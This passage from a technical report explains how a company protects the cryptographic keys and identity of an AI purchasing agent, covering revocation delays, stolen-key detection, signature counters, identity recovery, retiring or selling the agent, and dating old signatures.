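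The Board recommends automatic rotation, keys in HSMs or similar isolated systems, and a narrow scope for each key. It also recommends checking tokens against a record of those issued, which catches forged tokens even if their signatures are valid. Google checks tokens this way where it can.

### How long a stolen key stays usable

A company that discovers a theft can stop a key or credential in several ways:

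| Method | Longest delay after the decision | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop renewing a one-hour credential | 60 minutes | The thief can use it until it expires |
| Publish a revocation list that the bank fetches every ten minutes | About 10 minutes | The bank must decide what to do if it can't fetch the list |
| Have the bank ask the issuer about every request | Seconds | Payments depend on the issuer's server being online |
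| Send the bank a revocation message | Seconds | A lost message leaves the credential valid |

A credential typically lasts one hour, the lifetime of the sample token in Drake's proposal. If the company discovers the theft at a random moment, the current credential has 30 minutes left on average. The revocation list cuts the average wait to five minutes.

Ganesan's authenticator receives revocation messages from the company's login system and destroys the matching keys. It also triggers revocation if the agent's machine fails a new attestation check or if someone breaks the chain of action records. But destroying the authenticator's key does not disable a stolen copy, so the bank must also be notified of the revocation.

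These delays are usually small compared with the time it takes to detect the theft. Storm-0558 had access from at least 15 May 2023, and the State Department noticed 31 days later, on 15 June. Microsoft invalidated the key nine days after that, on 24 June, and took until about 27 June to clear stored data that could have kept the forged credentials working. The access may have begun before 15 May, because Microsoft's logs typically went back only 30 days.

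If a thief can keep renewing credentials and detection takes D minutes, the total exposure is

D + 60 without the revocation list, or D + 10 with it

For D = 31 days, or 44,640 minutes, the list shortens the exposure by about 0.1%.

Short lifetimes help more when the thief has copied a single credential and can't renew it, because that credential expires within an hour even if nobody notices the theft. The ten-minute list stops the thief sooner only if the company detects the theft within 50 minutes.

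Detection takes so long because signatures made with a stolen key are valid, and a thief who only reads email removes nothing. The State Department found the intrusion through an alert it had written for a log of mailbox access. At the time, Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence. The purchasing company could detect payment fraud within a day by comparing the bank's records with its purchase orders. To detect someone reading its email, it would need an alert for access from unfamiliar machines or at unusual volumes.

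### Detecting copies with a counter

Passkeys and Ganesan's authenticator can include in each signature a counter that must rise with every use. Suppose the last count the bank received was 40, and a thief then copies the payments key together with its counter. The thief makes a payment with 41, which the bank stores. When the genuine agent next tries to pay, it also sends 41. The number has not risen, so two copies of the key are probably in use. The bank can't tell which one is genuine, so it should block both.

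The bank gets this warning only after the thief's payment has gone through and the genuine agent has tried to make another. If the agent pays suppliers once a week, that could take a week. The counter also fails in these cases:

- The genuine agent has stopped using the key, so its number never collides with the thief's.
- The thief sends requests to the genuine device, which raises its one counter as usual.
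- The thief uses the copy at a service that the genuine agent doesn't visit.
- The device has no counter and always sends zero, which the passkey standard permits.

False alarms can also happen when a company restores a device from a backup that contains an old number, or when two simultaneous requests arrive in the wrong order.

After a warning, Ganesan's design revokes the key, while the passkey standard leaves the response to each service. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) advises websites to ignore the counter. In a discussion of the standard, Firstyear (2021) warned that when a counter goes backwards, a service might store the lower number, which would hide later signs of copying. For a payments key, it is worth blocking the key and calling the company, even if the warning is occasionally false. The bank should not treat a rising counter as evidence that no copy exists.

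### Who can restore a lost identity

Anyone with the power to restore an identity could also take it over. The company has three main options:

| Who restores it | How | How it could become a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians with backup shares | Enough of them combine their shares of the root key | The same number of custodians conspire, or a thief collects their cards |
| The operator of the identity service | An administrator assigns a new key to the name | A dishonest or deceived administrator assigns a criminal's key |
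| A quorum of outside parties | For example, three of five validators approve a new key | A fraudster deceives or bribes three of them |

Backup shares help with a broken device but not a stolen key, because they restore the key that the thief already has. An operator can deal with both and is usually the fastest option. The purchasing agent's operator can be the company itself. A personal assistant's owner may depend on an outside provider, as on the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky. According to AT Protocol's *Account recovery*, the provider that hosts an account holds its only rotation key by default. Users can add their own higher-priority key, which can reverse the provider's changes within 72 hours.

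Under this time limit, if someone replaces a key at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the owner has until 6 p.m. on Monday to reverse the change. An owner away for a long weekend may miss that deadline. A longer limit would give the owner more time but leave everyone else unsure for longer whether the new key is final. The system also needs a central directory to record when each change arrived, because a thief could put any date on a change.

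The current key should not be able to cancel a recovery on its own. Otherwise, someone who stole the key could block every recovery attempt by the real owner.

Outside parties don't need enough power to act alone. In one of Trust over IP's examples, three main keys have a weight of ½ each, two reserve keys have ¼ each, and a change needs a total of 1. If the company holds the main keys and two escrow services hold the reserves, any two main keys are enough, as is one main key with both reserves:

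½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1

The escrow services together have only ½, so they can't take over the identity, but they also can't restore it if the company loses all three main keys. This tradeoff suits the purchasing company because it can keep its main keys in separate buildings. A person with one laptop may prefer to give outsiders more power.

### Retiring or selling the agent

To retire the agent, the company stops it, settles its unpaid invoices, revokes its mandates and certificates, and asks the bank to remove the agent's keys. The company should also cancel any passwords or API keys the agent used, because they will otherwise keep working. It can then destroy the signing keys, but it must keep the email decryption key for as long as it needs to read old messages.

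Nobody should reuse an old agent's name, because a supplier might mistake the new agent for the old one. Drake's registry never reassigns names. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification*, which describes the system behind AT Protocol accounts, says that a final entry called a tombstone clears an identity's data and permanently deactivates the identity, although the usual recovery window applies. Without that window, a thief with a rotation key could destroy an identity in a single step.

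Selling the agent is harder because the seller may keep a copy of any secret it hands over. If it hands over a root secret, it can still compute every key derived from it, so the buyer should generate its own keys. In KERI, the seller can then publish an entry that lists the buyer's signing key and the hash of the buyer's next key, after which the seller's keys no longer control the agent's identity.

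The buyer also needs new certificates and mandates, since the old ones name the seller and carry its finance manager's approval. Banks and suppliers should learn of the sale before the buyer's first transaction so that they can reconsider their limits. Drake avoids the problem by making identities non-transferable. That rule is better for the purchasing agent, because the bank and suppliers are trusting the company rather than the agent. A buyer can still take the agent's software and give it a new name.

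### What old signatures are worth

A signature made with a retired private key still passes the mathematical check against the matching public key, so suppliers need that public key to verify past orders and packages. If the company retired the private key routinely and then destroyed it, the signatures made with it remain good evidence.

After a key is stolen, it matters when each package was signed, but the thief can put any date on a signature. Suppose a thief stole the code publishing key on 1 May and the company revoked it on 10 June. A package that an independent log recorded in March is safe from this thief, but one with only a March date in its signature could have been forged in June. The revocation notice should give the earliest date the theft could have happened, here 1 May or before, and the company should check and re-sign any genuine packages that suppliers can't date. If nobody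 can determine when the theft happened, as with the Microsoft key, the safe date may be years back.

KERI provides this ordering by letting an owner put a document's hash in the owner's key history. The document stays valid after later key changes because anyone can see which key was current when the hash appeared. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator regularly replaces the key that signs its action records, using a method that prevents someone who steals the current key from forging records for earlier periods.

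Independent dates also protect the bank and suppliers from the company itself. A company that regrets a large steel order could claim that someone stole its key the day before the order was placed. If the supplier has a dated copy of the order, along with the mandate and any fresh approval from the finance manager's passkey, the company would have to explain how the thief got those too.
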